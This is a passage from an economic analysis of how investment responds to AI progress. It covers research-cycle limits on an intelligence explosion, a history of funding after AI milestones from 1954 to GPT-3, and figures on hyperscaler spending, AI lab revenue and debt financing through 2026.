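More money does more to increase the work a laboratory can do in each research cycle than to shorten the cycle. If each experiment takes a month and depends on the result of the last, a laboratory can complete 12 steps in a year. With twice as many chips, it can try twice as many ideas at each step, but it still completes only 12 steps.

Trammell argues that growth models leave out this limit because they assume any number of researchers can work usefully at once. He imagines a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds. AI researchers would also need to avoid repeating each other's work and to combine their results.

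Better tools can raise the limit. An accurate simulation of the factory would let engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents lets a project use more chips. If such tools improve at least as fast as the number of effective researchers grows, the usual predictions of an explosion still hold. If they improve more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, Trammell expects a slower explosion. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up research without making it accelerate indefinitely.

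Nobody has measured how fast these tools improve. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to see when extra agents stop helping. He also points out that AI researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous, which might let them progress more in each round. Still, his argument weakens the case that a sudden increase in computing power would shorten the interval proportionally.

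### Investors who build in advance

Investors who expect human-level AI can place orders before it arrives, and many are already building years ahead. Shilov (2026), in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, reports that Nvidia's commitments to suppliers have reached $390 billion, up from $279 billion a quarter earlier. Most of the increase was for memory that Nvidia will buy over several years.

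Planning ahead has limits, as Anthropic found when it planned for tenfold growth. Manufacturers also have reason to be cautious, since they would be left with the factories if demand fell. In January 2026, Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether demand for AI would last, because TSMC was about to spend more than $50 billion in a year (Tom's Hardware, *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record-setting quarter*). Long-term orders like Nvidia's move some of that risk to the customer.

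Building early doesn't necessarily shorten the interval. It would provide more chips to run AI researchers on when human-level AI arrived, but human-level AI would also arrive sooner, before people had improved the software as much. Suppose it arrives when effective compute reaches a certain level. With twice as many chips, it arrives when the software is half as efficient. The AI workforce at that moment is the same size in both cases, by Ord's identity L = C × A.

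The interval could still be shorter, because less efficient software leaves more easy improvements to find. In Jones's equation, software's growth rate is δL^λ / A^β. Davidson's estimate of the return to software research corresponds to a β of 0.8 when λ is one. With that β, halving A while keeping L the same makes software improve about 1.7 times as fast at first. This estimate is rough, because it treats chips and software efficiency as interchangeable both for training AI and for running it.

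Early building could also lengthen the interval between human-level and superhuman AI if it left little room for further expansion. The effect depends largely on how many chips are still on order when human-level AI arrives. A data centre started two years earlier might open halfway through a one-year interval and speed up research for the remaining six months. How much new hardware arrived during a short interval would therefore depend mainly on what investors had expected several years before.

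## How funding responded to AI milestones before ChatGPT

Past milestones offer some evidence of what shapes investors' expectations. Funders had been reacting to AI's successes and failures for almost 70 years before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. South Korea's government responded to one success within two days, while the university behind another waited more than two years for its first grant. Funders also made sharp cuts twice, and researchers call the periods that followed "AI winters".

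### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

On 7 January 1954, an IBM computer in New York translated Russian sentences into English in front of reporters. According to Hutchins's *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, the program had only 250 words and six rules. IBM had built it with Georgetown University, and the developers had written some dictionary entries just to make particular sentences translate well. Leon Dostert, who led Georgetown's side of the project, still predicted that computers might translate in important fields within "five, perhaps three, years".

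The demonstration made front pages across the United States, but Georgetown got no official funding for further research until June 1956. By then, Soviet researchers had read about the demonstration and built their own prototype. Hutchins (2004) reports that Soviet interest seemed to have prompted the American grant. The grant was $100,000, mostly from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), whose director was a good friend of Dostert.

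Other groups also received money for machine translation. *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the US government's Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), lists the grants. Those from the National Science Foundation add up to about $19,000 in 1954, $430,000 in 1958 and $1.5 million in 1964. The Air Force's spending nearly quadrupled between 1956 and 1959, to $1.5 million.

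The demonstration doesn't fully explain this. At a conference in June 1952, a Defense Department official had already said that his department would probably pay for such projects. *The Dostoevsky Machine in Georgetown*, by the historian Michael Gordin, connects early machine translation to the Cold War and to American alarm at the rapid growth of Soviet science. The demonstration probably helped turn an existing interest into grants, but nobody knows how much the government would have spent without it.

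After about a decade of funding, ALPAC concluded that there was no useful machine translation and no immediate prospect of it. When Georgetown tried to produce usable translations in 1962, people had to correct the computer's output, which took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translation. Human translators were also easy to find. The US Employment Service had about 500 looking for work and no requests for a full-time translator, so even a much better program would have saved the government little.

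Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, says the ALPAC report ended substantial US funding of machine translation for about 20 years. But part of the decline came before the report. Georgetown received nothing after 1963, and Harvard's project ended in 1964. The Air Force's spending fell by more than 60% between 1959 and 1962, jumped to $2 million in 1964, and fell again to $680,000 in 1965. A few projects outlasted the report, including one at Wayne State University that continued until 1972.

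The size of the boom is uncertain too. ALPAC put the total at $19.8 million, but Hutchins thinks it was closer to $12 or $13 million, because much of the Air Force's money probably paid for computer equipment and some of the other grants went to research that had little to do with machine translation.

ALPAC still wanted the government to fund part of the field. Its chairman, John Pierce, recommended spending $2.5 million to $3 million a year on computational linguistics, the use of computers to study language. That was more than the government had been spending on machine translation, which by ALPAC's own count averaged just under $2 million a year.

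### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for much of the country's AI research, asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review the field in 1972. His review (Lighthill, 1973) was highly critical. It supported work on automation and computer models of the brain, but not basic research on robots and language. Lighthill thought real benefits were at least 25 years away, according to Policy@Manchester's *To every thing there is a season* (2018).

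British AI was still making progress. By 1973, researchers at Edinburgh University had a robot, Freddy II, that could pick parts out of a heap and assemble them. *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* (Howe, 2007) lists it among the remarkable achievements of those years, but funders evidently didn't see it as a reason to spend more.

The review also had causes unrelated to what AI could do. Howe, who later led Edinburgh's AI department, writes that the council ordered it after learning that the university's senior AI researchers were getting on badly. Edinburgh had also been pressing for an expensive American computer, according to an overview published with Lighthill's report. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) adds that the council was worried about costs and strongly indicated to Lighthill what it expected the review to find. That account draws on the work of the historian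 Jon Agar, whose *What is science for?* (2020) treats the controversy as a case study in how scientists think about the relationship between research and its practical uses.

The amount of money AI lost is harder to establish. Howe describes a massive, decade-long loss of confidence among British academics, and a lesser one among Americans. Edinburgh's AI department had only four academic staff by the early 1980s. The quarrels partly explain this, since the university had given one founder a separate unit and another had left for Sussex. Two more researchers moved to the computer science department in 1979.

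The United States also cut back, partly because Congress had told the Defense Department in 1969 to pay only for research with a direct military purpose. The department was the main American funder of AI. The first AI winter therefore followed both disappointing results and a change in what funders wanted from research.

### Expert systems and the race with Japan

AI next attracted large sums because a program called XCON saved a company money. XCON was an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it for the Digital Equipment Corporation, which began using it in 1980 to choose parts for customers' computer orders. By 1986, it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year.

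Other companies wanted systems like XCON. The AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988, according to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. XCON wasn't the only expert system, but it gave businesses a financial result they could verify.

Governments were responding largely to each other. In 1982, Japan launched its Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason using logic, which cost more than ¥50 billion (about $400 million). In 1983, the US Defense Department started the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the next decade, and Britain started the Alvey programme, worth about £350 million over five years, some of it from companies. The American and British programmes also covered work outside AI, such as chip design, so their totals overstate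 the increase in AI funding.

Howe attributes Britain's change of mind to the success of expert systems, but the timing fits fear of Japan just as well. Lobbying may have helped too. Policy@Manchester repeats a claim that the head of GEC, a large British electronics company, persuaded Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher to support Alvey against her instincts.

With this money, Edinburgh's AI department grew from 4 academic staff to 15. Howe founded a separate institute in 1983 to help companies use AI. It covered its costs from the start and soon had about 20 technical staff. The research base had survived the earlier cuts. During the AI winter, Edinburgh's researchers had developed a version of the programming language Prolog that strongly influenced the Fifth Generation project.

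The boom ended within a few years. In 1987, sales of specialised AI computers collapsed because ordinary workstations could do the same work for less. Companies also found expert systems expensive to maintain. XCON's staff had to keep thousands of rules up to date as products changed, and rules written for one task, such as ordering computers, couldn't be reused for another, such as diagnosing an illness. The Defense Department cut AI funding in the late 1980s, and Japan's project ended in 1992 without the commercial success its planners had hoped for.

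Investors had paid for a useful technology, as XCON's savings showed, but they expected it to spread much further than it did. The collapse was therefore not just the result of a demonstration fooling them.

### AlexNet and two kinds of funder

In 2012, three researchers at the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in an annual competition to recognise objects in photographs. A neural network learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. AlexNet's five best guesses all missed the correct label for 15.3% of the pictures, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. The team had trained AlexNet on two graphics cards made for video games.

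Large technology companies reacted within months. Google bought the team's small company in March 2013 and the AI company DeepMind in January 2014. Facebook set up an AI laboratory in December 2013.

Funding for AI startups also grew quickly. AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* (2017) compares figures from the data company CB Insights with the budget of the National Science Foundation's division for Information and Intelligent Systems, which includes AI.

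| Funding | 2012 | 2016 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in AI startups worldwide | About $0.6 billion | $5 billion | More than eightfold |
| Number of investments in AI startups | 160 | 658 | Fourfold |
| Budget of the US science foundation's division | $177 million | $195 million | Up 10% |

From 2012 to 2016, the number of investments quadrupled and their average size roughly doubled, to about $7.6 million. Total investment therefore rose about eightfold, or almost 70% a year. AI Impacts estimates around 50% a year, apparently because it spreads the growth over five years instead of four.

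After AlexNet, the government division's budget grew by only 2.5% a year, down from about 5% a year from 2009 to 2012 and below its two-decade average of 9%. One likely reason for the contrast with venture capital is that the foundation has to divide a budget set by Congress among many sciences, while a venture capital fund can move its money to whatever looks most profitable.

Estimates of public funding differ under a broader definition of AI. *Fact of the Week* (Dascoli, 2021) reports estimates by OECD economists, who measured the AI content of individual research projects. They estimated that AI funding from the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health rose from $100 million in 2001 to $1.6 billion in 2019, or about 17% a year. That total could include a biologist's grant to study proteins with machine learning, even if none of the money came from the division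 in the table. Some of the growth may therefore reflect scientists adopting AI as a tool, or describing their work differently, rather than a decision to spend more on AI itself.

The startup figures have a similar problem. They include companies that apply AI to health care or advertising, and once investors became interested in AI, more companies had a reason to say they used it. AI Impacts hadn't checked whether the data were reliable or complete.

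The figures also begin in 2012, so they can't show whether startup funding was already growing as fast before AlexNet. AlexNet was probably one important cause among several of the eightfold rise. Graphics cards were also getting better, companies were collecting more data, and neural networks had recently improved speech recognition. AlexNet's role is clearest in Google's purchase of the team's company.

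### AlphaGo, South Korea and China

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in Seoul, winning four games out of five. Two days after the last game, on 17 March, South Korea's government announced that it would spend 1 trillion won, about $840 million, on AI by 2020.

This was the fastest response described here, and President Park Geun-hye connected the plan to the "AlphaGo shock". But the match probably affected the plan's timing and publicity more than its content. Officials can hardly have designed a programme of that size in two days, and they already had six large companies ready to take part in a research centre, so some of the plan must have existed before the match. The announcement also left it unclear how much of the money was new.

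The pledge was also smaller than it sounds because it was spread over five years. It came to 200 billion won a year, or about 1% of the government's research budget. According to Futurism's *Boosting AI in South Korea*, each of the six companies planned to put in about 3 billion won. Their combined 18 billion won would be less than 2% of the government's pledge. The South China Morning Post's *Now it’s personal* later quoted analysts who thought South Korea was still far behind China and the United States.

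In July 2017, 16 months after the match, China's government published a national plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *The New York Times* reported that month that two professors who had advised the government on AI said Lee's defeat had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. Their account is direct testimony that AlphaGo mattered, though they had an interest in AI being taken seriously.

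But the government had been promoting AI since before the match. AI was among the priorities of its "Internet Plus" policy of July 2015. In 2016, the government announced a goal of an AI market of about 100 billion yuan, or $15 billion, by 2018. The 2017 plan set a goal of more than 150 billion yuan for the core AI industry by 2020 and more than 1 trillion by 2030.

If these goals measure roughly the same thing, the industry would have to grow by about 22% a year from 2018 to 2020 and by 21% a year over the following decade. So the 2017 plan extended the government's goals further into the future without requiring faster growth. AlphaGo may have influenced the 2016 goal too, since the government announced it two months after the match. All of these figures are goals for the size of the industry, not commitments of government spending.

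China had other reasons to act. The White House had published its own AI strategy in October 2016, and Chinese technology companies were investing heavily. The game may have increased political support for the plan and brought it forward, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that China started a national AI effort because a computer won at Go.

### GPT-3 and the investment boom of 2021

OpenAI announced GPT-3, a large language model, in May 2020. It could write fluent text and do many tasks after seeing a few examples in its instructions, though it made frequent mistakes. Within weeks, OpenAI let selected customers use it in their own products.

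Microsoft made its main commitment to OpenAI in July 2019, when it agreed to invest $1 billion. This was ten months before OpenAI announced GPT-3, so the model was partly a result of that investment. Microsoft then bought an exclusive licence to GPT-3's underlying technology in September 2020. Several people who had worked on GPT-3 left to found Anthropic, which raised $124 million in its first funding round in May 2021.

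Total private investment in AI changed by much more, but the changes are hard to attribute to AI milestones. Stanford University's AI Index reported that it more than doubled in 2021, to over $90 billion. Venture capital funding for startups of every kind also about doubled that year, when interest rates were near zero. In 2022, private investment in AI fell by about a quarter, although language models were still improving.

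Most of the 2021 increase therefore probably had little to do with GPT-3. The model had more influence inside AI laboratories, where it gave developers a reason to train larger models. OpenAI researchers had published scaling laws for language models in January 2020, and GPT-3 suggested that the models would keep improving at much larger sizes. This affected how companies spent their money before it clearly affected how much investors gave them.

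### What made the money last

Three features might explain why some milestones drew lasting money: paying customers, a visible route to further gains, and rivalry between states.

| Milestone | Paying customers | Route to further gains | Rivalry between states | What happened to funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation demonstration, 1954 | None | Seemed clear, but proved wrong | Strong | Rose for about a decade, then mostly ended in the US |
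| XCON, 1980 | Yes | Limited by hand-written rules | Strong from 1982 | Rose until about 1987, then fell sharply |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Soon afterwards | More data and larger networks | Weak at first | Startup funding was still rising in 2016 |
| AlphaGo, 2016 | Few | Uncertain outside games | Strong | Governments announced plans lasting several years |
| GPT-3, 2020 | A few | Larger models | Growing | Rose in 2021 and fell in 2022, along with other startup funding |

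Rivalry led governments to fund projects that had no customers. It seems to explain the Georgetown grant and the programmes of 1983 better than the state of the technology does. But rivalry with the Soviet Union didn't protect funding for machine translation in 1966, though the Cold War was far from over. ALPAC had compared the costs and found that human translation was a cheaper way for the government to read Soviet science.

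Paying customers weren't enough for the expert systems industry either. But developers could improve neural networks like AlexNet with more data and faster chips, without writing new rules for every task. Large companies could use each improvement in products they already sold, such as photo search and speech recognition, which made further spending worthwhile before anyone built a complete product around AI.

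A route to further gains is easier to recognise afterwards, though. In 1954, it seemed reasonable to think that a program with 250 words and six rules would translate far more with more of both. Funders had no reliable way to tell in advance that AlexNet would keep improving with scale and the Georgetown program wouldn't.

If these features matter, human-level AI should attract a lot of money. It would have customers in every office, and governments would be unlikely to ignore it. The route to further gains would be the least certain feature, since investors would have to believe that more spending could take AI beyond human professionals. The AI winters also count against Davidson's assumption that investors never lose interest, since funders lost interest twice.

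Announcements and company purchases came within days or months of a milestone, but the larger increases in spending took years. South Korea made its pledge quickly but planned to spend the money over almost five years. If the interval between human-level AI and superintelligence lasted only one year, a funding response at the usual historical pace would mostly come too late to affect it.

Funders may react faster now that companies have far more money and existing AI divisions. In the 1950s, Dostert had to persuade an agency to start funding a new field. A company that already has thousands of AI researchers and a data centre budget can expand both without that step.

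### Cases without a comparison

These episodes are famous partly because money followed them, or disappeared. A fair test would also include milestones that funders ignored. For example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but the budget of the National Science Foundation's AI-related division did not jump unusually around that time. From 1996 to 2011, the budget generally grew 4% to 20% a year. The exception was 2003, when it rose 60% with no famous AI milestone just before.

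There is also no comparison group to show what funders would have done without AlexNet or AlphaGo, so researchers can't tell exactly how much either one changed spending. Spending on similar technologies could give a rough idea, as venture funding does for 2021, but most of the episodes lack a comparison that good.

The amounts are hard to compare because funding plans differ in what they count as AI. AI Impacts' list of government plans includes a 2017 Pentagon request for $12 billion to $15 billion for AI weapon technology, about 60 times what the National Science Foundation requested that year for its AI-related division. The list also includes a Japanese science plan worth ¥26 trillion, which covered far more than AI. Adding such figures would make a few broad announcements look more important than all the money that went directly to AI laboratories.

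No published study seems to have systematically estimated how funding responds to AI milestones. Researchers have examined the reverse, how funding affects AI. Iori, Martinelli and Mina (2021), in *The direction of technical change in AI and the trajectory effects*, used 114,670 US patents to study how government-funded inventions influenced later work. Their influence was large, especially in the early years, and weakened as private incentives took over.

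*Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) presents a mathematical model of booms and busts. In the model, investment grows when there is both demand for a technology and a supply of products to meet it. The products gradually satisfy the demand, and investment then falls. If investment is too high, the system starts to swing between boom and bust, and the swings can become chaotic when several technologies depend on each other.

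The model may explain AI winters, but it doesn't estimate how much funding changes after a breakthrough. Roman and Bertolotti used it to reproduce booms and busts in sales of non-fungible tokens, a kind of digital collectible, not the history of AI funding. The model also leaves out committees like ALPAC, which ended a boom by reporting that there was little demand to satisfy.

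## Spending on AI since ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were together spending about $160 billion a year on data centres, chips, warehouses and other long-lived assets. They plan to spend more than four times as much in 2026. AI improved quickly over those years and began to earn large sums, so if investment feedback is strong, its effect should be visible in the spending figures.

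### Capital expenditure from 2022 to 2026

| Year | Capital expenditure | Change from previous year | Growth in computing power of AI chips sold | OpenAI and Anthropic's annual revenue rate at year end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion | +21% | – | – |
| 2023 | $154 billion | −3% | About sixfold | $2.1 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion | +56% | About 2.5-fold | $6.5 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion | +73% | About 2.5-fold | $30 billion |
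| 2026 | $777 billion (forecast) | +87% | About 2.5-fold so far | $105 billion (August) |

The spending figures come from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart covering the largest cloud and internet companies. Its total for 2025 is close to the roughly $410 billion that Fortune (2026) gives for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. The chip figures come from Epoch AI, and You and Bye compiled the revenue figures in *An update on AI's most important number* (2026).

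Vanguard uses analysts' consensus for 2026. The four companies' own plans come to as much as $740 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Amazon plans about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion.

Other counts for 2025 range from $359 billion, a Bloomberg calculation quoted in Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026), to almost $500 billion in Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release, nearing half a trillion dollars*. Epoch AI's count is higher because it includes Oracle and finance leases, which let a company use an asset now and pay for it over several years. Growth estimates differ less. Epoch AI finds that spending has risen by 70% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Vanguard's figures show average growth of 72%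 a year from 2023 to 2026.

Not all of this money goes to AI. In 2023, total capital expenditure fell slightly, but Nvidia's AI-related sales more than quadrupled, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Companies therefore seem to have first responded to ChatGPT by buying AI chips instead of other things. Total budgets rose only the following year. Companies can shift spending this way quickly but not indefinitely.

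Analysts expect the growth to end soon. In Vanguard's chart, spending reaches about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stays between $1.1 trillion and $1.2 trillion a year until 2030. But such forecasts have been poor even over a few months. The consensus for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion by July, according to The Next Web (2026).

### Money earned and money raised

Companies fund AI with revenue from AI products, profits from older businesses such as advertising, and money from investors. Only the revenue from AI products is money that AI has already earned. Companies spend the rest in the expectation that AI will earn enough to justify it.

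OpenAI had revenue of about $28 million in 2022. By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue at a rate of $105 billion a year, around a thousandth of the world economy. This total slightly overstates their sales, because Anthropic records the full price when a customer buys through a cloud platform, while OpenAI records only its own share. Growth may be slowing. OpenAI's annual rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

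The two companies differ in how far revenue covers their costs. In December 2025, Anthropic's optimistic projection was a loss of $5.2 billion for the year on revenue of $4.5 billion, according to Epoch AI. Forkast reports that Anthropic's revenue was $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $787 million a year earlier. Anthropic also reported its first profit that quarter.

OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter was $6.7 billion, and its loss had grown faster than its revenue, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*. In the third quarter, OpenAI took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), so it spent about $2.10 for every dollar it earned. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the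 company would spend $50 billion on computing power alone in 2026. At that rate, half a year of computing power would cost $25 billion, compared with revenue of $16.7 billion in the second and third quarters combined.

Investors cover the gap between what AI companies spend and what they earn. Private investment in generative AI, which produces text, images or code, reached $25 billion in 2023, almost eight times the 2022 total, according to *Beyond the AI Hype*, a report from the European think tank CFG. Stanford's AI Index put the figure for 2024 at about $34 billion. In March 2025, OpenAI announced a funding round of $40 billion, more than the whole field had received the year before. Anthropic raised $13 billion that September, almost three times its revenue for the year.

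Total private investment in AI fell to $96 billion in 2023. Investors were apparently moving money from other kinds of AI into generative AI, as well as adding new money. Stanford revises its totals between editions, so the $96 billion isn't comparable with the 2021 and 2022 figures in the history above.

The largest technology companies have mostly paid for AI with profits from older businesses. In the third quarter of 2026, advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in revenue, and capital expenditure was $34.9 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Some of that revenue comes from AI, which helps Meta choose which posts and advertisements to show, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

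Revenue from AI can also come indirectly from investors. Google Cloud's revenue doubled to $30.7 billion in the same quarter, and AI laboratories were among its fastest-growing customers. When a loss-making laboratory rents chips, the cloud company records a sale, but the money may have come from the laboratory's investors. If those investors lost confidence, the cloud company would lose some demand too.

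### The reasons companies gave

Companies usually explain their increased spending on AI by saying that customers want more than they can supply, and rarely by saying that AI has become more capable. In early 2025, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, cited strong demand and dismissed worries that cheaper models such as DeepSeek's would reduce spending, according to *Big AI Spending Continues to Rise*. In April 2026, all four companies pointed to growing demand. That October, Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, described extraordinary demand from AI laboratories, financial firms and other businesses, according to 凤凰网's *自由现金流首次转负，科技巨头AI投资引发担忧* (2026).

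Companies cite rivalry less often as a reason for spending. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was the most open about it. When Meta raised its planned spending from $39 billion in 2024 to $65 billion in 2025, he argued that it needed the chips to secure its lead in AI. When Anthropic made a large chip deal with Google and Broadcom in 2026, its finance chief, Krishna Rao, said the company was building capacity for its fast-growing customer base and also wanted its Claude models to "define the frontier", according to Neowin's *Anthropic's revenue run-rate surges to $30B, surpassing OpenAI*.

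Some companies also benefit from using AI themselves. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI improved products such as Search and YouTube and helped programmers work faster, according to S&P Global (2026).

Executives have a reason to tell shareholders that demand is driving their spending, since spending out of fear of falling behind would sound wasteful. But there is independent evidence of demand. Chip rents rose in 2026, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that even record spending wasn't buying enough computing power to serve every customer.

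A capability gain can affect spending through demand even if no executive mentions it. You and Bye suggest that AI agents for writing software passed a critical threshold around the time Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion. In April, it agreed to large expansions of its supply deals with Amazon and Google and added another supplier, CoreWeave. In about five months, a better product had led to more revenue and then to orders for more chips, which is probably the clearest example of investment feedback since ChatGPT.

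Anthropic's revenue growth explains less of the increase in the largest companies' planned spending. By 6 February, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend more than $630 billion in 2026, according to Angelo (2026). If that count and the analysts' consensus cover roughly the same companies, more than half of the rise from $485 billion to $730 billion came within about five weeks of the new year, before most of Anthropic's revenue growth. The companies may have expected demand for coding agents to grow, or they may have planned the increase anyway.

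### Spending accelerated, but chip growth slowed

In a simple accelerating loop, spending, computing power and capability would all grow faster over time. Spending has grown faster each year, by 56% in 2024, 73% in 2025 and a forecast 87% in 2026. But in October 2026, Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. AI still became much more capable while computing power was growing more slowly.

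Computing power grew exceptionally fast in 2023 because it started from a small base and companies were switching existing budgets to AI chips. Since then, it has grown at close to the rate expected from the rise in spending. If spending rises by 70% a year and each dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, computing power grows about 2.2-fold a year (1.7 × 1.3). So far, the additional money has sustained this fast growth but has not accelerated it.

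It is less clear whether growth is still slowing. Epoch AI sees some signs of this, but they aren't statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Google's chips show no such lull. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

Raw computing power also understates what the new chips can do. In the same series, capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Newer chips are better suited to running agents, which affects how many AI researchers a company could run after human-level AI arrives.

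Leading developers have also obtained more chips without waiting for world production to rise. OpenAI's data centres used 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. OpenAI's computing power grew even faster, about 17-fold in those two years, because the chips also improved. Anthropic started later and is now growing faster than OpenAI. It spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023 (Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*).

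This growth can't continue for long. OpenAI and Anthropic used about 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that if their computing power quadrupled every year while the world's tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could keep quadrupling their computing power only if worldwide spending more than doubled every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI dramatically sped up economic growth.

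### Spending more than they bring in

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capital expenditure. When it is negative, the company has to use savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building. Across Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, operating cash flow has grown by about 23% a year and capital expenditure by about 70%. In June 2026, Epoch AI extended these trends and found that the five companies' combined free cash flow would reach zero around the third quarter.

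Free cash flow turned negative at Alphabet and Meta sooner than their own trends implied. Those trends pointed to early 2027 for Alphabet and the third quarter of 2027 for Meta. Alphabet's free cash flow was negative by $5.9 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and by $9.1 billion in the third, as Gerut reports in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* (2026). Meta's was negative by $2.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026).

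One quarter's free cash flow can be misleading, though. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that changes in items such as inventory, unpaid bills and taxes contributed $21.2 billion less to Alphabet's cash than a year earlier. Without that swing, its free cash flow would have been about $12 billion. But some of the swing may be due to AI, because Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in nine months, while the company was selling its AI chips as complete systems.

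These companies can be profitable despite negative free cash flow, because a company pays for a data centre when it builds it but subtracts the cost from its profits over the years it uses it. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment in the quarter and subtracted only $8.4 billion for wear and ageing. Much of the cost will therefore reduce its profits in later years, whether or not AI earns enough to cover it.

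Alphabet raised $84.8 billion by selling shares in June, then another $12.4 billion from shares and $28.7 billion from debt in the third quarter. It expects to spend about $300 billion in 2027. Its operations generated about $180 billion in the year to September. Even if that rises by a quarter, Alphabet will need roughly $75 billion from other sources. Meta may have to raise hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to a filing described in EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026).

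This spending won't be easy to cancel either. Alphabet has listed $1.08 trillion of commitments, some of which last beyond 2031, as Rijo reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026).

So far, investors have been willing to lend. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) finds that nearly $50 billion of debt is funding a building programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion. About $15 billion pays for five data centres. The other $34.5 billion buys Google's AI chips for a separate company, which leases them to Anthropic for five years and uses the rent to repay the lenders.

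Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover most of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the chip debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of this protected debt and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without protection. Google gave similar support for the data centres.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power. Investors arranged much of the money before Anthropic's revenue jumped, which supports this conclusion. Lenders are also releasing the money for chips in about 16 stages as equipment arrives, so the pace depends on deliveries. But most of the lending relied on guarantees from richer suppliers, and Google's parent company is now selling shares to pay for its own data centres. A much larger expansion would need either more guarantors or lenders willing to lend to AI companies without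 guarantees.

The change also makes spending more sensitive to investors' expectations, because a company that needs their money every quarter can't ignore their doubts for years the way a company building with its own cash can.

### Faster than Davidson assumed

Davidson assumed that world spending on AI chips would double about every three years after wake-up, which is growth of about 26% a year. Capital expenditure growing at 70% a year doubles every 16 months and rises almost fivefold in three years. The comparison isn't exact, since capital expenditure includes buildings and power equipment. But Nvidia's AI sales, a closer match, have also grown by about 70% a year since their jump in 2023.

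Investors also seem to have reacted earlier than he assumed. In his simulation, they react when AI could add about $3 trillion a year to world output. You and Bye cite an estimate that the generative AI market was approaching $200 billion a year in 2026. Customers may gain far more from AI than they pay for it, but spending was already growing by more than 50% in 2024, when the market was much smaller.

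Davidson's forecast was closer to what happened for spending on the largest training runs. He assumed that the largest run's share of the world's chips would triple every year. Combined with growing chip sales, this implies that spending on the largest run would rise almost fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, though it has little data from after early 2025. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, spending on the largest runs has risen three- to fourfold a year.

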